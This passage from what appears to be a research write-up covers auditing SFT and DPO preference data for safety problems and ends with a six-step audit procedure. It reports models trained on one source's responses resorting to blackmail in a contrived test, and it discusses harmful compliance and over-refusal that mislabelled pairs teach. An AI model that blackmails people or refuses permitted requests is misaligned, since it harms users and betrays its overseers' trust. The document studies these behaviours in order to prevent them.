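No single ranking method is best for every problem. The judge did best on risky financial advice, which is easy to recognise by reading it, while the probe beat the judge on OLMo 2. The OLMo 2 behaviour depended on a combination of harm and formatting instructions, but telling the judge to consider instruction-following as well as toxicity did not help.

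Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) compares deleting examples with replacing their responses. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data. When the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the responses came from Olmo's data, where other models had written them.

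The researchers then replaced Gemini's responses to only small groups of prompts. Doing this for the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date removed the confusion about dates, and doing it for the 540 prompts that involved role-play removed the blackmail. Deleting either group of prompts instead had almost no effect, apparently because Gemini's remaining responses still taught the behaviour. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended much less on which model wrote the responses.

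### From SFT data to preference pairs

These results apply only partly to DPO, which learns from the difference between two responses. Any response used in SFT can pass on the general traits of the model that wrote it, but in DPO, traits that the chosen and rejected responses share mostly cancel out. A model's traits still matter if it wrote more of the chosen responses than the rejected ones, because they then become part of the difference. Deleting only that model's worst pairs would leave the rest of its influence in place. This could be one reason why dropping four source models worked better on OLMo 2 than removing individual pairs, though it also removed far more data.

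Filtering changed how often models refused in both settings, which is encouraging for safety triplets. Rosser and Lee's model refused less after they removed examples of refusal, and Xiao and Aranguri's refused more after they removed examples of compliance. For broader traits, such as flattery or tone, the results of filtering preference pairs may be as disappointing as those of filtering SFT data.

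Google DeepMind's comparison and the OLMo 2 results, where swapping worked better than filtering, both suggest that repairing a bad pair is better than deleting it. A developer could also write a new chosen response, such as a refusal that offers help. Goodfire lists targeted rewriting as a next step, but none of these experiments tested it with DPO.

Cleaning the preference data also can't undo everything a model learned during SFT. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training and found that SFT had the largest influence on the values they expressed. If a harmful behaviour is already present at the SFT checkpoint, the developer should audit the SFT data as well.

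### An audit procedure

1. Recheck each label with a second judge, preferably from a different model family than the one that made the labels. The judge should apply the developer's safety policy to the prompt and to each response separately. Swap the labels if the chosen response is harmful compliance or an over-refusal and the rejected one is good. If neither response is acceptable, write a new one or discard the pair. Scoring both responses in all 378,000 OLMo 2 pairs cost $500, so most developers can afford to check every pair.

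2. Break the errors down by source model and harm category. Use rates as well as counts, because a model that wrote half of the chosen responses will also have many of the errors. If one model wrote 5% of the chosen responses but 30% of the mislabelled ones, check the rest of its pairs or replace its responses. Look separately at requests with formatting instructions, fictional settings or hypothetical framing, where the OLMo 2 and Dolci labels often failed.

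3. Compare the length and style of chosen and rejected responses, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose chosen responses average 60 words on harmful prompts and 300 on harmless ones, while rejected responses show the reverse. With equal numbers of each, both sides average 180 words overall, although length almost gives away the label within each group. A simple classifier that sees only length, layout and opening words can show how much of the label a model could learn without considering safety.

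4. Read the extremes. Rank the pairs by the difference between the judge's two safety scores, or with a probe, and read perhaps 100 from each end. One end should reveal chosen responses that comply with harmful requests, and the other should reveal over-refusals. Also read 100 random pairs, because every ranking has a top and a bottom, even in a clean dataset. A sample is enough to estimate the overall direction of the data: in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, 1% of a dataset gave predictions similar to those from all of it. But 1% of Dolci would contain only two or three pairs from a group that makes up 0.1% of the data. It also helps to compare the chosen responses with what the current model writes. DPO on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, whose label problems Chehbouni and colleagues documented, made Olmo 3 less safe, because even the chosen responses were much less safe than the model's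 own.

5. Train a small model on three versions of the data: the original, the corrected one and one with the same number of pairs changed or removed at random. The random version is needed because any removal can weaken a behaviour. In Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice, random removal reduced harmful answers by a quarter. Start each run from an SFT checkpoint like the one the final model will use. If possible, repeat the comparison once with a larger model, since the problem in OLMo 2 grew with size.

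6. Test harmful compliance and over-refusal at every checkpoint, starting with the SFT model. Ask each harmful question plainly, with a formatting instruction and within a story, and do the same with its harmless look-alike. Use enough prompts to detect small changes. With the 250 safe prompts in XSTest and a true over-refusal rate of 5%, chance alone will often move the result by one or two percentage points, which is enough to hide the kind of slight increase that Xiao and Aranguri reported.
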